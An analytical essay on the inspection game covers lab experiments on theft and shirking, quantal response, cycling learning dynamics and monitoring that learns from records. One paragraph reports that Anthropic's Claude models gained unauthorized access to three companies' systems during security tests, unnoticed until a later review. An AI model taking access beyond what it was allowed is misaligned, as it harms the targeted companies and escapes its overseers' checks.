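Rauhut and Junker recruited 196 people in Leipzig, who first earned some money in a quiz. A computer then made half of them inspectors and half citizens. In each of 30 rounds, it sorted them into new groups of two citizens and two inspectors. Each citizen could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector was responsible for one citizen, could spend 5 points to find out whether that citizen had stolen, and earned 10 for exposing a theft. An exposed thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

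The model predicts that citizens will steal 50% of the time (k/r = 5/10), whatever the penalty. It predicts that inspectors will check 83% of the time (g/p = 5/6) when the penalty is 6, and 20% of the time (5/25) when it is 25. Rauhut and Junker ran one experiment with the low penalty first and another with the high penalty first, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of practice. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

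| | Theft, penalty of 6 | Theft, penalty of 25 | Inspection, penalty of 6 | Inspection, penalty of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Low penalty first | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| High penalty first | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced inspections, as Tsebelis would expect, but by much less than the model predicts. It also reduced theft, although the model predicts no such reduction.

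The players' payoffs help explain this, because citizens leaned towards the option with the higher average payoff without always choosing it. In the experiment that began with the low penalty, inspectors at first checked about half the time, so stealing was worth about 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points on average. A citizen who always chose the better option would have stolen every time, but people stole about 60% of the time. Under the high penalty, inspectors checked about 35% of the time, and stealing lost the thief an average of almost 4 points. The same citizen would never have stolen, but people still did so about 40% of the time.

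The inspectors behaved similarly. An inspection earned an average of 1 point when citizens stole 60% of the time and lost an average of 1 point when they stole 40% of the time. Inspectors checked more often in the first case, but not every time.

With the higher penalty of 25, inspectors still checked more than 20% of the time, so stealing was worse on average than not stealing, and people stole less.

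Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people's strategic reasoning is limited. They simulated players who misjudged how often the other side stole or inspected, some of whom also made random errors when choosing what to do. The simulation came closest to the human results when about half of each decision was calculation and half was noise. This match is limited evidence for their conclusion, because they looked for the amount of noise that fit results they already had, and they acknowledge that the kind of noise they assumed drives the simulation's results.

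Thirty rounds may be too few for practice to bring people closer to the equilibrium. In a companion article, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) compared people's choices with fictitious play, a learning model in which each player expects the other side to keep behaving as it has on average so far. He found that people learn only slowly in inspection games.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, later tested the other half of the claim by changing the inspectors' payoffs in an experiment with 200 people. A larger reward for catching thieves raises r, so theft should fall while inspections stay the same. Theft did fall, but inspections rose. Rauhut calls the effect on theft a "strategic incentive effect" and the effect on the inspectors' own behavior an "own incentive effect".

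### Quantal response equilibrium

In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a kind of equilibrium for players who make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose the better option more often than the worse one, and mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive. Each side's rate is still a response to the other's actual rate. In the usual version, the two rates have to satisfy

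v = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(g − m × p)))

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(v × r − k)))

The expression g − m × p is how much higher the payoff is from violating than from complying, and v × r − k is how much higher the payoff is from inspecting than from not inspecting. λ measures how sensitive players are to these differences. If λ is 0, each player chooses either action with probability one half. As λ grows, the violation and inspection rates approach those of the ordinary mixed equilibrium.

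For any λ between these extremes, a player's own payoffs affect their behavior. If the penalty rises and inspectors don't cut inspections enough to offset it, violating becomes less attractive, so people do it less often.

For the Leipzig payoffs, setting λ to 0.1 gives 55% theft and 51% inspection under the low penalty, and 34% theft and 46% inspection under the high one. These rates are much closer to what people did than the ordinary equilibrium is. Three of the four fall within the ranges for the experiment that started with the low penalty, and the fourth, inspection under the high penalty, is slightly too high. The fit is worse for the other experiment, where people stole more often than this under both penalties. Choosing λ to suit the data also makes the fit look better than it would if λ had been set in advance.

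Quantal response can't explain every experiment on stealing, though. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) let people take money from another participant and varied both the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. The design set both, so no inspector could offset a harsher penalty by checking less. Becker's model and quantal response both predict less stealing as these deterrents get stronger. In comparisons between different groups of subjects, people instead stole more, except when the deterrents were very strong. Selfish subjects behaved as Becker's model predicts, so the increase must have come from the others.

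### Fines and bonuses at work

Most other experiments use a workplace version of the game. An employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to pay for an inspection. If the employer finds the employee shirking, it doesn't have to pay the wage.

*Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports an experiment on fines for non-compliance and bonuses for compliance in an inspection game. In theory, a fine for shirking reduces shirking if the employer receives the money, because the fine then raises both r and p, as in Chiarini and Marzano's tax game. A bonus for working should increase shirking.

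Suppose working costs the employee 15 in effort, the wage is 20 and an inspection costs 8. The employer saves 20 by catching a shirker, so the equilibrium shirking rate is 8/20, or 40%. If the shirker also has to pay the employer a fine of 20, each catch is worth 40 and the rate falls to 8/40, or 20%. The inspection rate falls from 15/20 (75%) to 15/40 (37.5%).

If the employer replaces the fine with a bonus of 20, paid whenever an inspection finds the employee working, it becomes expensive to inspect an employee who is working. The employer therefore needs a stronger suspicion of shirking before it will inspect. At a shirking rate of v, an inspection saves 20v in wages on average and costs 8 + 20(1 − v). These are equal when v is 70%, so the bonus increases shirking.

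In the experiment, fines reduced non-compliance, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than theory predicts. This may be because people respond to their own payoffs, and a bonus for working gives employees a direct reason to work.

Quantal response allows for this. With λ at 0.1, it gives 58% shirking in the example without fines or bonuses, 29% with fines and 53% with bonuses. The bonus makes little difference, whereas in the ordinary equilibrium it raises shirking from 40% to 70%.

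Another workplace experiment is harder to explain with quantal response. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), employers and employees played together repeatedly, with some chance after each round that the game would end. The usual equilibrium had both inspection and shirking at 75%, but employers inspected 70% of the time and employees shirked only about 46% of the time.

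Each inspection cost the employer 15 and saved 20 if it caught a shirker. When employees shirk 46% of the time, an inspection loses the employer 5.8 on average. Quantal response predicts that employers who lose money by inspecting will do it less than half the time, whatever the value of λ. The most plausible explanation for the extra inspections is that employers were thinking ahead and paying for a reputation for checking, as in Andreozzi's model. An inspection that finds nothing today may still persuade the same employee not to shirk tomorrow.

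Repetition also allows better outcomes in theory. The employer could stop inspecting, and in return the employee could shirk only in, say, every tenth round. If either broke this arrangement, both would return to the ordinary equilibrium. Nosenzo and colleagues show that this arrangement can be stable if the game is likely enough to continue. It has to include some shirking, because an employee who always worked would earn no more than in the ordinary equilibrium and so would lose nothing by breaking the arrangement.

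In other versions of the experiment, employers could spend up to 5 points on punishing or rewarding the employee after seeing how the round went. Each point spent took 3 points from the employee or gave them 3. A selfish employer in a one-round game would never spend the points, but these employers did. When they could spend points only after an inspection, both punishments and rewards cut shirking to 29%. When they could spend them without inspecting, rewards cut shirking to 15%, while punishments worked no better than before. Employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards.

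Punishments and rewards also divided the gains differently. Punishments left employers better off but not employees, whereas rewards benefited both.

### When inspections cost more

The experiments above changed penalties and rewards. In *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, Dorris and Glimcher (2004) changed the cost of an inspection, which should affect only the violation rate according to the model.

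In their version, the employee chose between a safe option that paid half a unit and a risky one, equivalent to a violation, that paid a whole unit, or nothing if the employer inspected. The gain g is 0.5 and the penalty p is 1, so the employer should inspect half the time whatever an inspection costs. A successful inspection was worth r = 1 to the employer, so the violation rate should equal the cost. Dorris and Glimcher raised this cost in steps from 0.1 to 0.9, which should have raised violations from 10% to 90%.

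Five people played against human employers and eight against a computer. Two thirsty monkeys also played against the computer for water, choosing by looking at a red or a green target. The computer estimated how often its opponent took the risky option and tended to choose whichever response had the higher expected payoff. The human subjects had to learn the payoffs by trial and error, and nobody told them whether they were playing a person or a machine.

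People and monkeys both violated more often as inspections became more expensive, even though their own payoffs hadn't changed. But the violation rate rose less steeply than predicted. Both species violated more often than predicted when inspections cost 0.1 or 0.3, and the monkeys violated less often than predicted when inspections cost 0.7 or 0.9. People made much the same choices against a computer as against other people, and monkeys playing the computer chose similarly.

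Quantal response predicts this kind of error, because mistakes pull extreme rates towards 50%. Dorris and Glimcher suggest another reason for the extra violations at low costs. The safe option pays employees the same whether or not the employer is inspecting, so they can find out only by taking the risky one. An employee who wants to know whether inspections have stopped therefore has to violate occasionally.

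Dorris and Glimcher also recorded 52 neurons in a part of the monkeys' brains that helps select eye movements. When a monkey chose the risky target, the neurons' average activity was about the same whatever the cost of an inspection, even though the monkey chose that target much more often when the cost was high. This fits the idea that the two options are equally attractive in equilibrium, even when players choose one far more often than the other. The evidence is indirect because it depends on these neurons tracking how attractive an option is compared with the alternatives.

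Dorris and Glimcher analysed only the employees' behaviour, so their experiment can't show whether monitoring stays constant as it gets more expensive. Rauhut found in 2015 that inspectors check more often when a catch pays more, so human inspectors would probably check somewhat less often if inspections cost more.

Chimpanzees came closer to the prediction. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which two chimpanzees each pressed a left or right button for food. One, like an inspector, won if the buttons matched, and the other won if they didn't. Across three games, the experimenters changed only the matcher's payoffs. The model predicts that the matcher will press right half the time in all three games, and chimpanzees in that role generally came close. It predicts that the other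 player will press right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and the chimpanzees' averages were 50%, 73% and 79%.

In the third game, which Martin and colleagues call an inspection game, the chimpanzees' choices differed from the predicted rates by an average of 2 percentage points. The choices of two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, differed by about 13. The chimpanzees had played more rounds, but they were still closer to the predictions when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 rounds. They also seemed to adjust more to their opponents' recent choices, though this analysis left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal strongly favoured one side of the screen.

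Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may be particularly good at this kind of competition because they practise it throughout their lives. This explanation is tentative because the two species played under different conditions. For example, the chimpanzees were mothers playing against their own children, while the people were strangers. But the result shows that players can get close to equilibrium even when nobody explains the game or tells them their opponent's payoffs.

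### Evidence from tax audits

Laboratory players risk small sums and know that they are in an experiment. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment using the real tax returns of more than 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

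The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Being audited or receiving a letter led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income others had reported.

This pattern roughly fits the model. Checking a wage against an employer's report costs the authority almost nothing, so k is close to zero and evasion should be too. Finding unreported cash takes an examiner's time, so some evasion can persist. The pattern also supports the suspicion of Graetz and colleagues that many "habitual compliers" are people with little opportunity to cheat. But comparing the two kinds of income doesn't isolate the effect of k, because nobody assigned them at random, and an audit may also be less likely to detect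 missing cash than a missing wage.

The random audits and letters provide a clean test of how taxpayers respond to enforcement. When an audit seems more likely, people evade less, as both Becker's model and the inspection game predict. The experiment can't distinguish between the two models because their predictions differ on what the tax office does next, and here the office was following an experimental plan.

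The Lima experiment has the same limitation, because the city's capacity to seize money was fixed. The Italian auditors that Di Porto and colleagues studied did choose their own targets, but without random audits it is hard to tell how firms responded. To test the whole model, a tax authority would have to change the penalty or the cost of an audit in randomly chosen districts, let local offices set their own audit rates, and measure evasion for several years through a separate set of random audits.

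## Do the two rates settle down or keep cycling?

At a violation rate of 5% and a monitoring rate of 10%, neither the factories nor the overseer has a reason to change. But the equilibrium calculation doesn't explain how they would reach those rates, because it assumes that each side already knows the other's. People in experiments had to learn the other side's rate, and they learned slowly.

Replicator dynamics are a standard way to model gradual learning. They are equations in which a choice spreads in proportion to how much better it pays than the average. Imagine many factories that sometimes copy each other, and many inspectors who do the same. The two rates then change as follows:

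dv/dt = v(1 − v)(g − p × m)

dm/dt = m(1 − m)(r × v − k)

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a rate changes. The last bracket is the payoff advantage of violating or inspecting, as in the quantal response formulas. The factors v(1 − v) and m(1 − m) slow the change when almost everyone is doing the same thing, because there are then few people to copy or few left to switch.

Suppose 5% of factories are dumping, but a staff shortage has cut the monitoring rate from 10% to 1%. The shortage ends, and both sides keep learning, starting from those rates.

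| Phase | Violation rate | Monitoring rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both rise | 5% → 9.6% | 1% → 10% |
| Violations fall, monitoring rises | 9.6% → 5% | 10% → 33% |
| Both fall | 5% → 2.1% | 33% → 10% |
| Violations rise, monitoring falls | 2.1% → 5% | 10% → 1% |

With so few inspections, dumping pays and more factories take it up. Once more than 5% of them are dumping, inspections are worth their cost, so monitoring rises too. Violations start to fall when monitoring passes 10%, because dumping no longer pays. Inspections remain worthwhile until violations are back down to 5%, so monitoring keeps rising until it reaches 33%. Inspectors then find too few violations to justify the cost and cut back. Violations keep falling until monitoring drops below 10%, when dumping pays again. Both rates return to where they started, and the cycle repeats.

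### Why the cycle neither grows nor shrinks

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive a quantity that stays constant as the two rates change. If both sides learn at the same speed, it is

v^k × (1 − v)^(r − k) × m^g × (1 − m)^(p − g)

This quantity is largest at the equilibrium and falls off in every direction, like the height of a hill. The two rates follow a contour line around the hill, so they return to their starting values and never reach the equilibrium at the top. The size of the loop depends only on those starting values. If the staff shortage had cut monitoring to 5% instead of 1%, violations would have swung between 3.7% and 6.5%, and monitoring between 5% and 17%.

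The average rates over a cycle are the same for every loop. Dividing the first equation by v(1 − v) gives

d/dt ln(v / (1 − v)) = g − p × m

Over a full cycle, v returns to its starting value, so the left-hand side adds up to zero. The right-hand side must too, so m averages g/p. The same reasoning applied to the second equation shows that v averages k/r. On average, therefore, the factories dump 5% of the time and the overseer inspects 10% of the time, even if neither rate ever settles.

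Tsebelis's result therefore holds for the averages, but a higher penalty can still raise the peaks in violations. Suppose the violation rate is 5% and the monitoring rate is 10% when the government doubles the fine to 20. The equilibrium monitoring rate drops to 5%, so the two rates start to cycle around the new equilibrium. Violations fall to 3.4%, then climb to 7.0% before falling again. Someone who evaluated the policy during the first fall would conclude that the higher fine was working.

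Ishikawa and Fontanari call these loops "stable limit cycles", but the term doesn't fit their own equations. A stable limit cycle is a single loop that nearby paths approach, so a system knocked off it returns. Here, every starting point has its own loop, and a disturbance moves the system to another one. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, say that the cycles in zero-sum games are not limit cycles. The difference matters in practice because, under these equations, the swings caused by a staff shortage continue at the same size after the shortage has ended.

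### Other ways of learning

Cycling doesn't depend on people copying each other. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules in which players favour whatever would have worked best so far, but never switch to it too abruptly. Replicator dynamics are a special case. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. This is true even if the two players use different rules within the family.

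The factory game isn't zero-sum, but rescaling the overseer's payoffs and adding a bonus for each side makes it so. After dividing by 10, the overseer loses 0.5 for an inspection and 10 for a missed violation. The overseer then gets an extra 9 whenever the factory dumps, and the factory gets an extra 0.5 whenever the overseer inspects. Neither side controls its own bonus, so the bonuses don't affect what either should do. The two payoffs now add up to zero in all four outcomes. For example, when an inspector catches the factory dumping, the factory loses 8.5 and the overseer gains 8.5.

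Dividing the overseer's payoffs by 10 makes it learn more slowly, because these rules respond to the size of a payoff difference. This changes the shape of the loops, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the rates keep returning close to their starting values even after this kind of rescaling.

Flokas and colleagues found that under the same family of rules, a mixed equilibrium never attracts the paths around it, whether or not the game is zero-sum. Two running scores help explain why. One is the total payoff from dumping minus the total from complying, and the other is the total payoff from inspecting minus the total from not inspecting. Changes in the first score depend only on the monitoring rate, and changes in the second depend only on the violation rate. So if the two scores are plotted against each other, a small patch of starting points may stretch and bend as it moves, but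 its area stays the same. The patch therefore can't shrink to a single point, as it would have to if the equilibrium attracted every path nearby.

The two rates can converge to a nearby equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. If an inspection costs 120, for example, they settle at no monitoring and constant dumping.

### Learning in steps

All of these results assume that both sides adjust continuously, but a tax office may set its audit plan once a year, and developers train AI models in separate updates. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the difference geometrically. If continuous learning moves around a circle, a learner that moves in steps follows the tangent and ends up slightly outside it, so each step starts from a larger circle than the one before.

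In the factory example, if both sides update about 31 times per cycle, each responding to the other's latest rate, small swings almost double in size every cycle. With about 300 smaller updates per cycle, they grow by only 7%. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares the continuous version to a weight bouncing on a spring, whose energy stays constant. Each discrete step adds a little energy.

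Eventually, the swings get so large that the rates spend most of their time near 0% or 100%. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes this drift for a common step-by-step version of replicator dynamics. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that if the players also choose at random and learn from each choice, the expected time for the rates to return to the middle range after leaving it is infinite. For an overseer, this would mean long periods with hardly any inspections, followed by sudden crackdowns.

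Taking turns stops the outward drift. If the overseer waits for the factories' new violation rate before updating its own, the errors largely cancel and the swings stay about the same size. Bailey and colleagues prove this for games in which strategies can be any number, as long as the steps aren't too large. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which makes the mathematics harder. Nan and Iyengar (2025) allow for such limits in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*. They show that with turn-taking and small steps, the average strategies approach equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of updates, though the strategies themselves may not settle.

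The rates can settle if the players try to anticipate each other. Suppose each side responds to a forecast that the other's rate will change again by as much as it just did. When violations are falling, the overseer then starts to cut back on monitoring before they reach 5%. In the factory example with about 30 updates per cycle, small swings now halve with every cycle instead of almost doubling. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists several methods of this kind that settle at an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Flokas and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because these methods respond to more than the running scores.

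### What the cost of monitoring does to the cycle

The closed loops also require every inspection to cost the same. Suppose each additional inspection costs more than the last, with the total cost C(m) = 4m + 5m² from the earlier example. The equilibrium is still 5% violations and 10% monitoring. But when monitoring is above 10%, the last inspection costs more than 5, so the overseer starts to cut back while violations are still above 5%. When monitoring is below 10%, the next inspection costs less than 5, so the overseer starts adding inspections before violations have risen to 5%. Both reactions come earlier than in the original cycle, and small swings shrink by about three quarters each cycle.

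With the steeper cost C(m) = 25m², the damping is so strong that the rates approach the equilibrium without circling it at all.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues reach a stable equilibrium with an inspector that sees the current violation rate and immediately chooses the best monitoring rate for it, rather than learning gradually. The population still copies whichever behavior is more profitable. With the cost 25m², the inspector's best monitoring rate is twice the violation rate, up to 100%. If 3% of factories are dumping, it inspects 6% of the time, which is too little to deter them, so dumping rises. If 8% are dumping, it inspects 16% of the time, and dumping falls. The violation rate moves steadily to 5% from either side.

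Whether the two rates settle also depends on inspection costs rising as monitoring increases. If every inspection cost 5, the best monitoring rate would jump from 0% to 100% as violations passed 5%. Violations would hover around 5%, but the overseer would keep switching between inspecting everyone and inspecting nobody.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider an inspector who takes into account how today's monitoring will affect future crime. The equilibrium rates are the same, but they are now a saddle point, so some paths lead towards them and most lead away. They call this equilibrium unstable, although an inspector who can choose the whole plan could choose one that leads to it.

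If each additional inspection costs less than the last, the two rates spiral away from the equilibrium whenever they start near it. Costs could fall this way if surveillance is expensive to set up but cheap to extend. The inspector then hardly enforces the rule when crime is low and cracks down when it is high, repeatedly doing too little and then too much.

### When one side adapts faster

A faster overseer might seem certain to make violations more stable. Under replicator dynamics, it depends on what disturbed the equilibrium.

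Suppose again that a staff shortage has cut monitoring to 1% while violations are at 5%. The overseer's learning speed then strongly affects the violations that follow.

| Overseer's speed compared with before | Range of violation rates | Range of monitoring rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 0.1–25% | 1–33% |
| The same | 2.1–9.6% | 1–33% |
| Ten times | 3.9–6.3% | 1–33% |

The averages are 5% and 10% in every row, but a slow overseer lets violations reach 25% before it catches up.

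Suppose the overseer is inspecting 10% of the time when a temporary shock, such as a brief rise in waste-treatment prices, pushes violations to 10%. Violations then swing between 2% and 10% however fast the overseer learns. Faster learning only widens the swings in the monitoring rate. At ten times the original speed, that rate rises to 89% and later falls to about two in a billion.

Speed doesn't help because of these extremes. The overseer quickly learns to inspect almost everyone, then quickly learns to inspect almost nobody. A practice that spreads by copying grows in proportion to how common it already is, so when almost no inspectors are inspecting, even fast learners take a long time to bring inspection back, and dumping spreads in the meantime. The overseer in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model avoids this because it can go straight to the best rate from any starting point.

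The shape of the loops depends only on the ratio of the two sides' learning speeds, so factories that learn ten times as fast have the same effect as an overseer that learns ten times as slowly. If factories quickly share a new way of dumping while the overseer revises its plans once a year, a brief lapse in monitoring can lead to a large outbreak of dumping.

### When chance ends the cycle

In a town with 100 factories, about two are dumping at the first cycle's low point of 2.1%. If both happen to copy a compliant neighbour, no factory is left to copy dumping from, and dumping disappears for good. Inspecting could disappear in the same way. A state that the system can't leave is called an absorbing state.

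Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated this with 1,000 citizens, half of whom start as criminals, and 100 inspectors, half of whom start by inspecting. In each step, a citizen and an inspector play the game, and each then compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer. If the peer did better, the player may switch to the peer's choice, and a larger difference in payoffs makes the switch more likely. Because both groups are finite, chance eventually ends the cycle, so the useful question is how often it ends without crime.

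For a fixed gain from crime, crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very high or barely larger than the gain. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between. Under a very high penalty, the loop passes close to zero crime, where chance can easily eliminate the last criminals. Under a penalty barely larger than the gain, the loop passes close to full inspection. If the last inspector who doesn't inspect then switches, inspection becomes permanent, and even this light penalty is enough to end crime.

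Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that a high penalty does suppress crime, which would resolve Tsebelis's paradox. But the penalty must be large in absolute terms, not just compared with the gain from crime. In their model, a larger penalty makes criminals who have been caught switch strategies faster, while the inspectors, whose payoffs haven't changed, become slow by comparison. This relies on measuring both groups' payoffs on the same scale. There is no obvious reason why a tax inspector should take longer to learn because tax evaders face bigger fines.

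They also found that when there are very few inspectors, the outcome depends on the starting crime rate. One citizen and one inspector can switch in each step, so a small group of inspectors changes much faster in percentage terms than a large population of citizens. If the crime rate starts below k/r, the inspectors quickly learn that they earn more by not inspecting. Once they have all stopped, there is no one left inspecting for them to copy, and crime spreads to everyone. If the crime rate starts above k/r, they all learn to inspect, and crime disappears. With the factory's payoffs, a town where 3% of factories were dumping would end up with all of them dumping, while a town that started at 8% would end up with none, regardless of the size of the fine.

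This isn't advice to let crime rise. In the model, having few inspectors only makes them learn faster as a group, whereas in an office with a limited budget it would make inspections less likely. The outcome also depends on nobody ever trying something that none of their peers is doing. An inspectorate that had stopped all its visits would presumably resume them if every factory in town were dumping, and a single new offender could restart crime in a town without inspections. Occasional experiments like these would keep either state from being permanent.

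### When people copy their neighbours

In the models so far, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Perc, Donnay and Helbing (2013), in *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior*, put people on a grid, where each interacts with four neighbours and sometimes copies one of them. They also add a third group, ordinary people who neither commit crimes nor inspect. Criminals take from ordinary people, inspectors catch criminals, and ordinary people do better than inspectors because inspecting lowers an inspector's payoff.

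When inspection costs are low and crime isn't too tempting, criminals spread into areas full of ordinary people, inspectors replace the criminals, and ordinary people then replace the inspectors. Crime keeps returning as these waves move across the grid.

Raising the cost of inspection can abruptly change which group survives. Suppose the penalty is 10, a crime yields 2 and an inspector earns 5 for each criminal caught among the four neighbours. The share of each group hardly changes until the cost reaches about 5.6, when inspectors take over the whole grid. At about 6.1, criminals take over instead. The outcome depends on which group dies out first. If criminals eliminate the ordinary people while some inspectors survive, the inspectors then displace the criminals. But if ordinary people replace the inspectors first, the criminals take over because no inspectors are left to stop them.

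Distant connections make the cycle more fragile. When Perc and colleagues replaced between 5% and 10% of the links between neighbours with links to random people elsewhere, the local waves merged into swings across the whole population. The swings became so large that two of the three groups died out, leaving either ordinary people or criminals, depending on the payoffs.

The inspectors in this model are private individuals who watch their neighbours, so it describes a neighbourhood better than a tax office. The evidence that real crime follows such cycles is also thin. Perc and colleagues point to American robbery rates, which rose from the 1960s, fluctuated around 200 per 100,000 people for two decades and fell in the 1990s. D'Orsogna and Perc (2014), in *Statistical physics of crime*, note that American crime rates fluctuated between 1960 and 2010 without a lasting decline. But one large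 rise and fall in fifty years could have many causes, including unemployment and changes in the age of the population. A better test would be whether each peak in violations comes before the peak in monitoring, as the model predicts.

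## What happens when an overseer relaxes because it has found nothing?

An overseer records a violation only when it happens in a case it inspects. If factories dump 5% of the time and the overseer inspects 10% of cases, it will record violations in 0.5% of all cases. If dumping then doubled to 10% while the overseer halved its inspection rate to 5%, it would still record violations in 0.5% of cases. A low count can mean that factories are complying or that the overseer is inspecting few cases.

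Clean inspections provide evidence about the violation rate, but it builds up slowly. Ten in a row would happen 60% of the time if factories dumped at a rate of 5%, and 11% of the time at a rate of 20%. By the usual statistical standard, an overseer needs 59 clean inspections in a row to rule out a violation rate of 5%. That takes about 590 cases if it inspects 10% of them, and nearly 3,000 if it inspects 2%. An overseer that relaxes after a quiet spell therefore takes longer to find out whether relaxing was a mistake.

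Counting violations per inspection would help, because that figure would double along with the dumping. But it measures the violation rate only if inspectors choose cases at random, and they usually go where they expect trouble. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* describes New York City's search for homes that landlords had illegally divided into smaller units. When inspectors followed up the complaints that seemed most serious, they found conditions bad enough to order the occupants out in 13% of cases. After analysts began predicting violations from city data, the figure rose above 70%. The predictions clearly helped inspectors find bad buildings, but we can learn little from the higher figure about the buildings they stopped visiting.

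A clean record can also mean that nobody has checked the evidence. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that Claude models from the AI company Anthropic gained access to three companies' systems during security tests, and that neither Anthropic nor the three companies noticed at the time. Anthropic discovered the intrusions only when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs, after its competitor OpenAI had disclosed a similar breach.

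### Learning from inspection records

The economists Yeon-Koo Che, Jinwoo Kim and Konrad Mierendorff built a model of this problem. An early version, *Predictive Enforcement* (2024), warned that police who rely on past data may over-police neighbourhoods with a history of crime. The August 2026 version covers monitoring in general and assumes that the risk of violations changes over time, unseen by the overseer.

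Suppose factories can dump waste only when a rogue haulier is working in the area. When he is there, the risk is high, and about one factory a day gets a chance to dump. When he is away, the risk is low because nobody can dump. Each kind of period lasts 100 days on average, and the overseer can't tell which kind it is in. Monitoring everything costs 5 a day and catches every violation, while each missed violation does 100 in harm.

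Let q be the overseer's estimate of the probability that the risk is high. As long as inspectors catch nobody, it changes according to

dq/dt = a(1 − q) − b × q − s × v × m × q(1 − q)

Here a is the rate at which low-risk periods turn into high-risk ones, b is the rate at which they turn back (both 0.01 a day in this example), and s is the number of chances to dump per day while the risk is high (1 here). The violation rate, v, is now the probability that a factory dumps when it gets a chance. The terms with a and b pull the estimate, q, towards 50%, since the haulier may have come or gone. The last term lowers the estimate when the overseer looks and finds nothing. If the overseer isn't looking (m = 0), that term disappears, because the absence of catches is then no evidence about the risk. If the overseer catches somebody, q jumps to 100%, because violations happen only when the risk is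 high.

Che and colleagues compare three policies. A static overseer ignores its records and always assumes the long-run average risk of 50%. A myopic overseer updates its estimate but inspects only when the immediate benefit justifies the cost. An optimal overseer also counts the value of what it might learn from an inspection.

Suppose to begin with that factories dump at 20% of their chances, whatever the overseer does.

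| | Static | Myopic | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspects everything while its estimate is above | Always | 25% | 12% |
| Monitoring rate once the estimate falls to that level | – | 13% | 36% |
| Average loss per day | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |

The myopic overseer stops full monitoring when its estimate falls to 25%, after about three weeks without a catch. At that point, an inspection prevents an average of 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 = 5 in harm, which equals the cost of inspecting. If the overseer stopped inspecting altogether, its estimate would drift back up and it would have to start inspecting again, so it inspects just enough to hold the estimate at 25%.

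The myopic overseer gains nothing from keeping records. When its estimate is above 25%, it inspects everything and loses 5 a day, like the static overseer. At 25%, it loses an average of 5 a day whether it inspects or not. The records would save it money only if its estimate fell well below 25%, where it could safely skip inspections. But the estimate can't fall that far, because the overseer stops inspecting once it reaches 25%. Che and colleagues prove that the myopic and static policies always cost the same in the long run.

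The optimal overseer keeps inspecting everything until its estimate falls to 12%. At that point, an inspection prevents only 2.4 in harm on average and still costs 5. The overseer accepts the loss because a catch would reveal a high-risk period, in which further inspections are well worth their cost. (These figures are for an overseer that cares as much about future losses as about today's.)

### How curiosity deters violations

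Suppose the factories decide for themselves whether to dump, with the usual gain of 1 and fine of 10, but can't see the overseer's records. They are indifferent between dumping and complying if the monitoring rate during high-risk periods averages 10%.

| | Static | Myopic | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation rate when a factory gets a chance | 10% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Overseer's average loss per day | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |

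Factories get a chance to dump only half of the time, so the static overseer's 10% matches the 5% of the original game. The violation rate is slightly higher with the myopic overseer. The optimal overseer also values inspections for the information they provide, so less dumping is enough to keep it inspecting, and the factories have to dump less to remain indifferent. The overseer's interest in information partly substitutes for a formal commitment. Che and colleagues prove that it lowers the violation rate compared with a myopic overseer. They don't prove the same for a static one, though it holds in this example.

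They also find that a higher penalty reduces violations if the overseer is optimal, as Becker would predict, but not if it is static or myopic. The effect can be very small. In this example, doubling the fine lowers the violation rate under the optimal overseer only from about 6.9% to 6.8%.

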